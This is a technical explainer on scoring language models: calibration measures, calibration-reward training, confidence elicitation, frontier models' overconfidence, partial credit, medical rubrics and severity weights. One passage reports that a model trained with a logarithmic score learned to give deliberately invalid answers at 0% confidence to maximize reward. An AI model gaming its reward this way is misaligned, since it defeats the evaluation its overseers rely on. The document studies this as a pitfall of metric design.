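The model that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help a user who can check only half of the answers choose which ones to check. A random half would contain about 15 of the 30 errors. The overconfident model in the last row has the worst Brier score of the three, but a user who checked the answers it marked 80% would find 25 of the errors.

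Overconfidence of this kind is also easy to correct. Anyone with a record of the model's past answers can read its "100%" as 90% and its "80%" as 50%, as long as the questions stay similar. Relabelling can't help with a model that states 70% for every question, because its stated probabilities don't distinguish the answers that are more likely to be right.

### Calibration error and ranking

Most papers on language models report expected calibration error (ECE) as well as the Brier score. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between mean stated probability $\bar q_b$ and accuracy $\bar a_b$ in each bin:

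$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar q_b - \bar a_b \rvert.$$

In the example, the overconfident model has an ECE of 0.20 and the other two have an ECE of zero, so ECE does not distinguish the model that always gives 70% from the one that gives either 90% or 50%.

The result also depends on the bins. Suppose a model says 81% for 100 answers, of which 91 are correct, and 89% for another 100, of which 79 are correct. One bin from 80% to 90% gives an ECE of zero because the errors cancel, while bins half as wide give 0.10. But narrow bins hold fewer answers, so chance alone can produce larger gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 50%, the number correct will differ from five by about 1.2 on average, which adds an error of about 0.12 in that bin. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes an estimator that uses held-out data to avoid this inflation, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring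 Calibration* (2026) points out that no method can estimate the squared version of the error consistently without assumptions.

The choice of bins sometimes has little effect on expected calibration error (ECE). In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), a comparison of models on medical questions, other ways of binning changed each model's ECE by at most 0.005.

Ranking measures ignore the size of the stated probabilities. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher stated probability. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half a win. It is 0.5 for the model that always states 70% and 0.74 for both of the others.

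Comparing AUROC with the Brier score shows whether a correction has made a model's assessments more informative or only better calibrated. Terven and colleagues used 500 labelled examples to rescale Qwen3-14B's assessments of its own TriviaQA answers. The Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, but AUROC stayed at 0.779, so the assessments separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The separate copy that they trained to judge answers improved on both counts, with an AUROC of 0.852 and, after rescaling, a Brier score of 0.154.

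Accuracy complicates comparisons between models. If a model always says 70% but gets 80% of its answers right, its Brier score is 0.17, as good as that of the well-calibrated model that told easy questions from hard ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) that this effect distorts real comparisons: across 40 comparisons of two models on a dataset, the gap in accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with the gap in ECE, so the more accurate model tended to look better calibrated. When they compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, many of the apparent advantages shrank, and rankings often reversed. This method removes the effect of accuracy but ignores the questions that only one model got right, a median of 22% of all questions.

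### From thresholds to the Brier score

The Brier score is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers in the previous section. On the scale that Terven and colleagues use, answering at threshold $t$ earns $c - t$ and abstaining earns 0. A model that states $q$ and acts on it will answer at every threshold below $q$ and abstain at every threshold above it. Adding up its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

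$$\int_0^q (c - t)\,dt = cq - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[c - (q-c)^2\right].$$

The last step uses $c^2 = c$, which holds when $c$ is 0 or 1. Up to scale, the total is the negative Brier score plus a term for being correct. He, He and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and note that twice the total is the training reward that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

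The Brier score is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who does not know what threshold users will apply and treats all thresholds as equally important. Other weights on the thresholds produce other proper scores, a result that Moon traces to Schervish in 1989 and Ehm and colleagues in 2016. The logarithmic score weights each threshold $t$ by $1/(t(1-t))$. These weights apply to the points a model loses compared with one that has the answer key, which are $1-t$ for withholding a correct answer and $t$ for giving a wrong one. Because the weights are very large near 0 and 1, the logarithmic score penalizes confident errors heavily.

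The choice of weights reflects an assumption about users, and equal weights may not suit them. A hospital that acts only on answers with a stated probability above 90% has little use for a model's ability to tell a 20% chance from a 40% chance, but the Brier score weights those thresholds the same as any others. On the penalty scale of Kalai and colleagues, an equally weighted average gives a score of $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so an error at 100% again receives an infinite penalty. *BAS* (2026) also builds a proper score by adding up answer-or-abstain decisions over many thresholds, and finds severe overconfidence even in frontier models.

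### Training on a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues reward a model with $c - (q-c)^2$, the binary mark minus the Brier score. When the model states the true probability $p$ that its answer is correct, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% probability, has a perfect Brier score but receives no reward.

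The logarithmic score can favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. A wrong answer given at 0% confidence earns zero, whereas an honest attempt has a negative expected reward unless its chance of being correct is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options and very little evidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave an invalid answer at 0% almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not do this, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the one trained with the Brier score.

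In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so many could not be answered from the text. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a probability. The table compares this model with one trained in the ordinary way on binary marks.

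| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Six other datasets, accuracy | Six other datasets, ECE | Six other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, plus a second model that rates answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
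| Binary mark minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and removed most of the calibration error. It also reduced calibration error on datasets the model had not trained on, though the remaining error of 0.21 is still large. Asking the binary-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward improved calibration far more than the prompt did.

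Most of the improvement on HotpotQA was in calibration. The new model's Brier score was 0.21, against 0.37 for the binary-trained model. But a model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a 62% probability would have scored about 0.24, so telling good answers from bad ones accounts for only a small part of the gain. On CommonsenseQA, the binary-trained model looked well calibrated only because the probabilities it gave, always 85% to 100%, happened to match the roughly 90% accuracy that every method reached.

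Later attempts to use this reward have had mixed results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a 437-step training run on Qwen3-14B in which average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The runs were only lightly tuned, so they do not show that the method fails in general. A plausible explanation, from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model outputs, so a model that almost never states 30% has little chance to learn that 30% would score better.

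The training questions may matter too. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model used the whole range of probabilities, perhaps because many of its training questions lacked the text needed to answer them. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the same reward and three similar ones left most stated probabilities high on mathematics problems. Some newer methods don't depend on the model trying a better number. For example, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with a readout that training can adjust directly.

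He et al. dropped the stated probability and trained a model to adjust its behavior to a threshold in the prompt. The model from an earlier attempt, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), did not do so. He et al. blame a common step in the training algorithm, which divides the scores of a group of replies by their spread. Many groups contain only two different scores, and in those groups the division makes the gap between the scores the same size whatever the penalty.

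When training omitted that step and gradually reduced the rewards at high thresholds, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still below 90%. Its average score across thresholds was 0.214, compared with 0.235 for a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward. With 30 billion parameters, it scored higher than the model trained with their reward, 0.261 to 0.236. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so neither difference is enough to establish which method is better.

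The model trained to follow thresholds has one clear practical advantage, because the other model stated only round probabilities such as 0.7 and 0.8. With that other model, a user who wanted a threshold of 0.75 got the same answers as one who wanted 0.8.

### Four ways to get a probability

Asking for a number is the simplest method, and it works with any model. The number is not just decoration added afterwards. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, altered and blocked parts of models' internal activity and found that an estimate of confidence forms around the answer, before the model has to state it. The estimate also contains information that the probabilities of the answer's words do not. But small models often fail to put it to use. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters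 state nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. (Models can also use words such as "likely", but someone then has to decide what number each word stands for.)

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and an evaluator can read off the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. These probabilities depend on phrasing, since "24.8" and "about 24.8" split the probability of what is really the same answer. They are also too high when the model has reasoned first, because by then it has settled on an answer. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the binary-trained model's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, but also the highest AUROC of any method, 0.72. A variant called P(True) shows the model a proposed answer and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Many companies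 do not let outsiders see token probabilities.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times. If seven of ten replies give 24.8 as the heat content of coal coke, the model's estimated confidence in that figure is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and the evaluator must recognise replies that mean the same thing. The method also fails when a model has learned a wrong figure and repeats it every time, because the estimate is then 100%.

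Internal probes are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. They need access to that activity and a set of labelled answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 for probes on questions where the models' stated confidence was hardly better than chance. But a probe can be much worse on new kinds of question. The one Damani and colleagues tried had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the six other datasets.

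Which method looks better depends partly on the measure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compares two methods on the same 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were correct. Token probabilities averaged 97% and had an ECE of 0.442, while the probabilities the model stated when asked averaged 55% and had an ECE of 0.152. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.644 and 0.648, and a simple rescaling reduced the ECE of the token probabilities to 0.157. Asking the model therefore gave better-calibrated probabilities but almost no extra information about which decisions were correct. This may help explain why, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes, earlier studies disagree about which method is better.

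### What frontier models state

Tests of frontier models in 2026 mostly find that they are overconfident, though by very different amounts. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions required calculation, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some had answers that could be known only by having been at a certain place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

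One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar score, though it answered 82.7% of questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated their overall accuracy as the probability for every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer improved on that baseline by 0.103 and Gemini by 0.040, which suggests that the volunteer had a better sense of which answers were right. Internet access may account for much of this, since a person knows whether a search has turned up the answer.

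Newer models can still be overconfident. In *Jev in Medicine*, GPT-6 Sol's average probability for its chosen option was between 8.4 and 16.0 percentage points above its accuracy, depending on the benchmark. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how models answer questions from supplied evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average probability of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and somewhat overconfident when it was buried in other material.

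A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. On the agent tasks in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than an open model with 32 billion parameters, but the calibration error of its forecasts was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

The most extreme result comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. Every estimate was at least 50%. After the researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate for these was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10% for every problem would have earned a better score of about 0.09.

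The estimates were still useful for choosing problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but nine successes, some of which relied on the same method, are too few to estimate it precisely. The design probably exaggerated the overconfidence. The model listed the problems to which it gave the highest probabilities, and this kind of selection tends to favor problems whose estimates are too high. It also could not state a probability below 50%.

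### Answers that contain many claims

A biography or a medical summary may make dozens of claims, so a single probability for the whole answer is ambiguous. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being correct. The expected share of correct claims is 95%, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A model that states 95% could be well calibrated about the share of correct claims and badly overconfident about the whole answer being correct, so the prompt has to specify which quantity the model should estimate.

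Claims in the same answer are rarely independent. If a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of its claims will be wrong together. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 95% when the claims are always right or wrong together, and zero when no two errors ever occur together. The separate probabilities alone cannot determine where in this range the chance of a perfect answer falls.

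Researchers therefore score the claims one at a time. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to split an answer into claims of at most 15 words. A separate checker, which may search the web, rates each claim, and the method rescales the ratings against known results. A user can then look for evidence on the low-rated claims without rejecting the whole answer. If the answer needs a single score, the method takes the average or the minimum of the claims' probabilities. The average estimates the share of claims that are correct. The minimum is only an upper limit on the chance that every claim is correct. In the example, the minimum would be 95%, but the true chance could be 36%.

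*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains the answering model to write its claims separately, with a probability for each, so that a user can drop claims below a chosen threshold. This extends the choice between answering and abstaining to parts of an answer, and the Brier score still applies to each claim. But the average score over claims depends on how finely the text is divided. A model can also improve its average by adding safe, trivial statements, such as that a famous physicist studied physics, while its one important claim remains a guess.

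## Partial credit and the severity of errors

A long answer can be mostly correct but wrong on the one point that matters. To score it, an evaluator has to decide how much credit to give the correct parts and how much to deduct for each error. Test makers award partial credit in four main ways: they add a middle class between right and wrong, count correct claims, use a weighted list of criteria, or give marks for the steps of an argument. Some also weight errors by the harm they could do. These choices can change which of two answers ranks higher and how quickly models seem to improve.

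### A class between right and wrong

The simplest method adds one class, such as "partially correct", and gives each reply in it a fraction $\alpha$ of a mark. If a model gives $c$ correct and $p$ partially correct replies to $N$ questions, its score is $(c + \alpha p)/N$. AA-Omniscience labels "25" a partially correct reply to the coal coke question but in effect sets $\alpha$ to 0.

The value of $\alpha$ affects how precise a model should try to be. Suppose a model is sure that the rounded figure is 25, but its best guess at the decimal has only a probability $q$ of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the precise guess is worth $2q - 1$ on average and the rounded figure is worth $\alpha$. Guessing the decimal pays only if

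$$q > \frac{1+\alpha}{2}.$$

This is 50% when $\alpha$ is 0 and 75% when $\alpha$ is 0.5, so partial credit encourages a model to round when it is unsure of the detail.

The boundaries of partial credit are hard to draw. Jackson and colleagues instruct their grading model to treat "28.1 million" as only a partial answer when the reference is 28 million, because it gives more detail than the question requires. Yet "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million. A height of 1.75 metres is also correct when the reference is 1.73, although the instructions require numbers to match to the last significant figure.

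### Counting supported claims

With long answers, an evaluator can avoid a vague middle class by splitting the text into small claims and marking each one right or wrong. The best-known method is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes the two steps. A language model first divides the text into atomic facts, which are short statements containing a single piece of information. It then checks each fact against a reference source, and the score is

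$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{number of supported facts}}{\text{total number of facts}}.$$

A biography with 20 facts, 17 of them supported, scores 85%. Every individual mark is still binary, and the grading comes from the average.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that pieces of information in the source don't contradict each other or overlap, and that every fact is equally important. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because a hospital discharge summary with one wrong fact out of 20 scores 95% whether the error is in the clinic's name or a drug's dose.

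The formula also ignores what an answer leaves out, so an answer with only three safe facts about a person scores 100%. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google addressed this by combining the share of facts that are supported, $P$, with a measure of completeness, $R = \min(S/K, 1)$. Here $S$ is the number of supported facts in the answer, and $K$ is the number a reader wants, which the evaluator has to choose. The score is $2PR/(P+R)$. With $K = 20$, the answer with three safe facts scores 0.26, and the biography with 17 supported facts out of 20 scores 0.85.

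*Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) replaces this choice with a reference answer. It splits both the model's answer and the reference into facts, keeps only the reference facts that bear on the question, and tries to match the two sets one to one. Unmatched reference facts are omissions, and unmatched facts in the model's answer count against the model even if they are true.

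Methods also differ in how they treat claims that are not simply true or false. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and counts only supported claims as successes. In an answer with 16 supported claims, two irrelevant, one unverifiable and one non-factual, 80% of the claims would count as successes, although only 5% are known to be false. VeriScore, a 2024 successor to FActScore, checks whether each claim is verifiable.

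As with Brier scores averaged over claims, the result depends on how finely the software splits the text. The statement that Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912 is wrong about the second year (it was 1911). It scores 0% if treated as one claim and 50% if split into two. *DecMetrics* (2025) cites research showing that fact-checking methods are sensitive to this choice, and proposes ways to measure the quality of the splitting.

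### Weighted rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with different weights, that a grader uses to mark an output. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the company's health rubrics assess qualities including accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and appropriate referral to care.

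*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. The model replies to the last message in a conversation, and an LLM judge decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. Let $w_j$ be the points for criterion $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The score for the conversation is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)}.$$

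A reply's score is the points it receives divided by the total of the positive points. Criteria that describe undesirable behaviour carry negative points, so a bad enough reply scores below zero. The overall score is the average across conversations, which all count equally regardless of how many criteria they have.

Under the grading prompt reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a reply gets no partial credit within a criterion. If it satisfies only two of three requirements, it does not meet the criterion. When a criterion lists examples, however, the reply doesn't have to mention all of them. A physician who writes one 9-point criterion with three requirements therefore sets a stricter test than one who writes each requirement as a separate 3-point criterion.

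Longer replies have more chances to meet criteria. HealthBench Professional, a later test of clinical tasks, therefore adjusts for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula for a reply of $\ell$ characters with an original score of $s$:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000).$$

With the report's values of $c$, each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.9 percentage points on HealthBench Professional and 7.8 on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original test. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B, a medical model, wrote about 4,100 characters per answer and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,700. Calculated from those lengths, the unadjusted scores were roughly 41.7% for KMed-31B and 38.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjustment reversed their order, giving KMed-31B 25.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2%.

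A reader who wants a short answer may agree with the new ranking, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on a weight unrelated to medicine.

When HealthBench Professional came out, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported scores of 43.7% for physicians' answers, 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 59.0% for the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

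Small differences between models' scores may not mean much. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol 4.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional, while the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, which ran the models without extended reasoning, reported a lead of only 1.3 points. A score of 60% also does not mean that 60% of the answers were safe to follow, since every answer could have scored 60% and contained a dangerous mistake.

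OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) continues this use of expert knowledge with a benchmark of realistic mental health conversations that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

### Marks for the steps of a proof

FActScore and HealthBench mark each item separately, but the steps of a mathematical proof depend on one another. Markers at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) give each solution from 0 to 7 points, and researchers have adopted this scale for models. A rubric in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) defines the top grades as follows:

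| Points | What the solution establishes |
|---|---|
| 7 | A complete proof, apart from harmless slips |
| 6 | A complete proof with one minor, local defect |
| 5 | A nearly complete proof with one substantial but subordinate gap |
| 4 | Major progress, with an essential part unresolved |

Most incomplete attempts at hard problems earn 0 to 2 points. If a central claim is false or unjustified, the steps that rely on it earn nothing, but other valid steps keep their points. Suppose a proof has three parts worth 2, 2 and 3 points, and only the second relies on the first. The proof loses 4 points for an error in the first part but only 2 for an error in the second.

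Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed the same principle in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* when they inserted errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They penalised mistakes in fundamental steps more heavily because a solution with a gap there typically loses points on other criteria too.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, reduced the scale to four ratings: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for a partial one and 0 for an incorrect one. Their human experts could still give any whole number. The large gap between 1 and 6 means that a partial proof earns far less credit than an almost correct one. If half of a model's proofs are almost correct and half are incorrect, it earns 43% of the points, whereas a model whose proofs are all partial earns 14%. With equal steps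 between the ratings, both would earn 33%.

A model's score can also differ greatly depending on whether graders mark its proofs or only its final answers. In Luong and colleagues' 2025 tests, GPT-5 got 65.6% of short-answer problems right but earned only 20.0% of the points on an advanced set of proofs. Grok 4 got 73.1% of the short answers right but earned 18.6% on the proofs. The method of marking does not explain all of the drop, because the two sets contained different problems and the advanced proofs were harder on the whole. On an easier set of proofs, GPT-5 earned 59.0%.

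### Weights for severity

Translators have long graded errors by severity. Reviewers using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that grew out of a European research project in the early 2010s, mark and classify every error in a translation. A minor error does not stop readers from understanding the text. A major error seriously affects its meaning or usefulness, and a critical error makes it unfit for its purpose or could cause serious harm. The reviewers add up the penalty points for these errors and usually divide the total by the length of the text.

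| Who set the weights | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM's developers, early default | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| MQM's maintainers, current default | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google, 2021 | 1 (0.1 for minor punctuation) | 5 | 25 for text too garbled to count as a translation |

Weighting a major error at 5 points or 10 can easily change a ranking. A translation with seven minor errors, at 1 point each, ranks below one with a single major error under the current weight of 5, but above it under the early weight of 10.

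Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell translation systems apart. This is a sensible statistical reason, but it is not evidence that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

HealthBench's negative points are severity weights too. Physicians set them for each criterion rather than using fixed classes, so the same mistake can carry a larger penalty in a conversation where it would be more dangerous.

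Another clinical scale, from *PatientAgentBench* (2026), rates how well an AI agent communicates with a patient. The lowest score, 1, is for failures such as communicating so poorly that critical health questions go without an adequate answer, or openly judging the patient's choices. To reach a higher level, a conversation must also meet the requirements of every level below it. The grader gives a 4 when a conversation is too short to assess and a 5 only when the agent has demonstrated good communication. The average score could therefore rise just because more conversations were short.

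### When good parts cannot make up for a bad one

Suppose a medical rubric has three positive criteria, worth 10, 10 and 5 points, and one negative criterion, worth −8 points, for recommending a dangerous dose. Answer A meets all three positive criteria but also recommends the dangerous dose. Answer B misses one of the 10-point criteria and recommends nothing dangerous.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
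|---|---|---|
| Positive points | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Penalty for a dangerous dose | −8 | 0 |
| Weighted score | 17 of 25, or 68% | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| Result if any critical error fails the answer | fail | 60% |

The weighted score is compensatory, meaning that good performance on some criteria can make up for bad performance on others, so it ranks the dangerous answer first. A rule that fails any answer with a critical error is non-compensatory, since no number of good points can offset the dangerous dose.

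A larger penalty would not solve the problem, because even HealthBench's maximum of −10 would only bring answer A down to a tie with answer B. The same penalty also lowers the score less as rubrics get longer. If both answers met further criteria worth 35 points, A would score 87% and B 83%, and the dangerous dose would lower A's score by 13 percentage points instead of 32. To guarantee that a dangerous answer never scores above zero, the penalty would have to be at least as large as the sum of all positive points.

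Claims can also be combined in a non-compensatory way. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, tests a method that splits a claim into atomic facts and applies a conjunctive rule, accepting the claim only if every fact passes. If four of a claim's five facts were supported, FActScore would give it 80%, while a conjunctive rule would reject it.

Non-compensatory rules also have drawbacks. They discard information, since an answer with one critical error fails the same way as an answer with five. They also magnify grading mistakes. If a rubric has ten critical criteria and a judge wrongly reports a violation of each one 3% of the time, independently, about 26% of answers with no critical errors will fail. A model that only tells patients to see a doctor might never make a critical error, but it would be of little use.

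In Britain's practical driving test, a candidate can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but a single serious or dangerous fault means failure. A medical benchmark could similarly require both a minimum weighted score and no critical errors. Its results should then include the share of answers with a critical error as well as the average score, because averaging across answers also lets good answers offset dangerous ones. A model that scores 95% on every answer has the same average as one that gives 95 perfect answers and five that score zero for a dangerous mistake.

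### How the metric changes apparent progress

Partial credit also affects how progress looks. Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only when all ten are right, which happens with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
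|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80%, exact match hardly changes in absolute terms. It then rises by 49 percentage points as accuracy per token goes from 80% to 95%. Someone who looked only at exact match could conclude that the ability had suddenly appeared. A small test strengthens that impression, because a model with 50% accuracy per token would have about a 91% chance of getting none of 100 questions right.

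This arithmetic was central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps came from the metric. They rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and found fairly steady improvement instead of jumps.

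The 2022 paper had already tested part of this explanation. On three tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, it compared exact match with metrics that give credit for partly matching text. The jumps appeared under all of them, and the paper concluded that exact match was not a complete explanation. Three tasks are enough to show that exact match doesn't cause every jump, but too few to show how many it does cause.

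A later reply, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), questions whether the smoother metric measures the ability. On a task where models unscramble words, token edit distance improved steadily with scale at first and then levelled off. It barely separated easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to exact match, so forecasting one would be little help in predicting the other. This is a good objection for word puzzles, since an answer can contain most of the right letters without the model having found the word.

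Both sides were partly right. A jump in one metric can be real even when another improves smoothly, because a user who needs all ten tokens goes from almost never getting a usable answer to getting one more than half the time. But a developer who wants early warning of that change should also track a partial score, if it predicts the full one. The simple formula is not enough for this forecast, because wrong tokens, like wrong claims in a long answer, tend to occur together. If they always did, exact match would equal the accuracy per token and improve just as smoothly.

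### Whether partial credit suits code and proofs

Code and proofs are common examples of work that deserves partial credit because they have many parts, but a nearly correct program or proof may be useless. A proof with a gap leaves its theorem unproved. If each step of a ten-step proof independently has a 95% chance of being valid, the whole proof has only about a 60% chance of being valid. A program that fails one test in ten may fail the one that checks whether it blocks intruders.

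The share of tests passed is also a poor measure of how close a program is to working. A missing bracket can stop a program from running, so it passes no tests even though a programmer could fix the error in seconds. A program that always returns "no" passes eight tests out of ten if "no" is the right output for eight of them, yet none of its code may be worth keeping.

A better measure is how much work the output saves. If repairing it takes time $r$, including the time to find the fault, and starting from scratch takes time $s$, a natural score is $1 - r/s$. Suppose a program would take two hours to write from scratch. An obvious fault that takes 15 minutes to fix gives a score of 0.875. A hidden fault that takes three hours to find and fix gives −0.5, which means the programmer would have finished sooner without the model.

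The olympiad rubric in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* follows this idea in part. A flawed proof earns 6 of 7 points only if the repair takes a few lines, needs no new idea and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged. No amount of correct work on a route that cannot reach the conclusion earns points. But the grader has already found the defect, often with the help of a reference solution. A user without a reference has to check every step, so the proof may be worth much less to them than six sevenths of a correct one.

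Partial credit makes sense for code and proofs when an expert will finish the work, or when developers want to compare models that rarely produce a complete solution. Binary grading is better when software will run the code without review or a mathematician will build on the theorem, because the result then has to be correct as a whole.

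## How consistently graders apply a scale

Partial credit is less reliable when graders apply the scale differently. If one grader gives a proof 6 points and another gives it 4, the proof's score depends partly on who graded it. Many evaluators therefore prefer yes-or-no questions, on which graders agree more often. Some of that increase in agreement is real, but some occurs because graders are more likely to match by chance when they have only two options.

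### The case for yes-or-no marks

hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) puts the practical case to engineers. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective, so people draw it in different places, and graders often choose a middle mark to avoid a hard decision. A 3 can then mean either that an answer is mediocre or that the grader couldn't make up their mind. A yes-or-no question forces a decision and takes less time.

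Rating scales probably need smaller samples than pass-or-fail marks to detect a difference, although the same article argues that they need larger ones. If marks on a fine scale are roughly normally distributed, converting them to pass or fail at the median discards information, so an evaluator needs about 57% more answers to detect the same small difference between two models.

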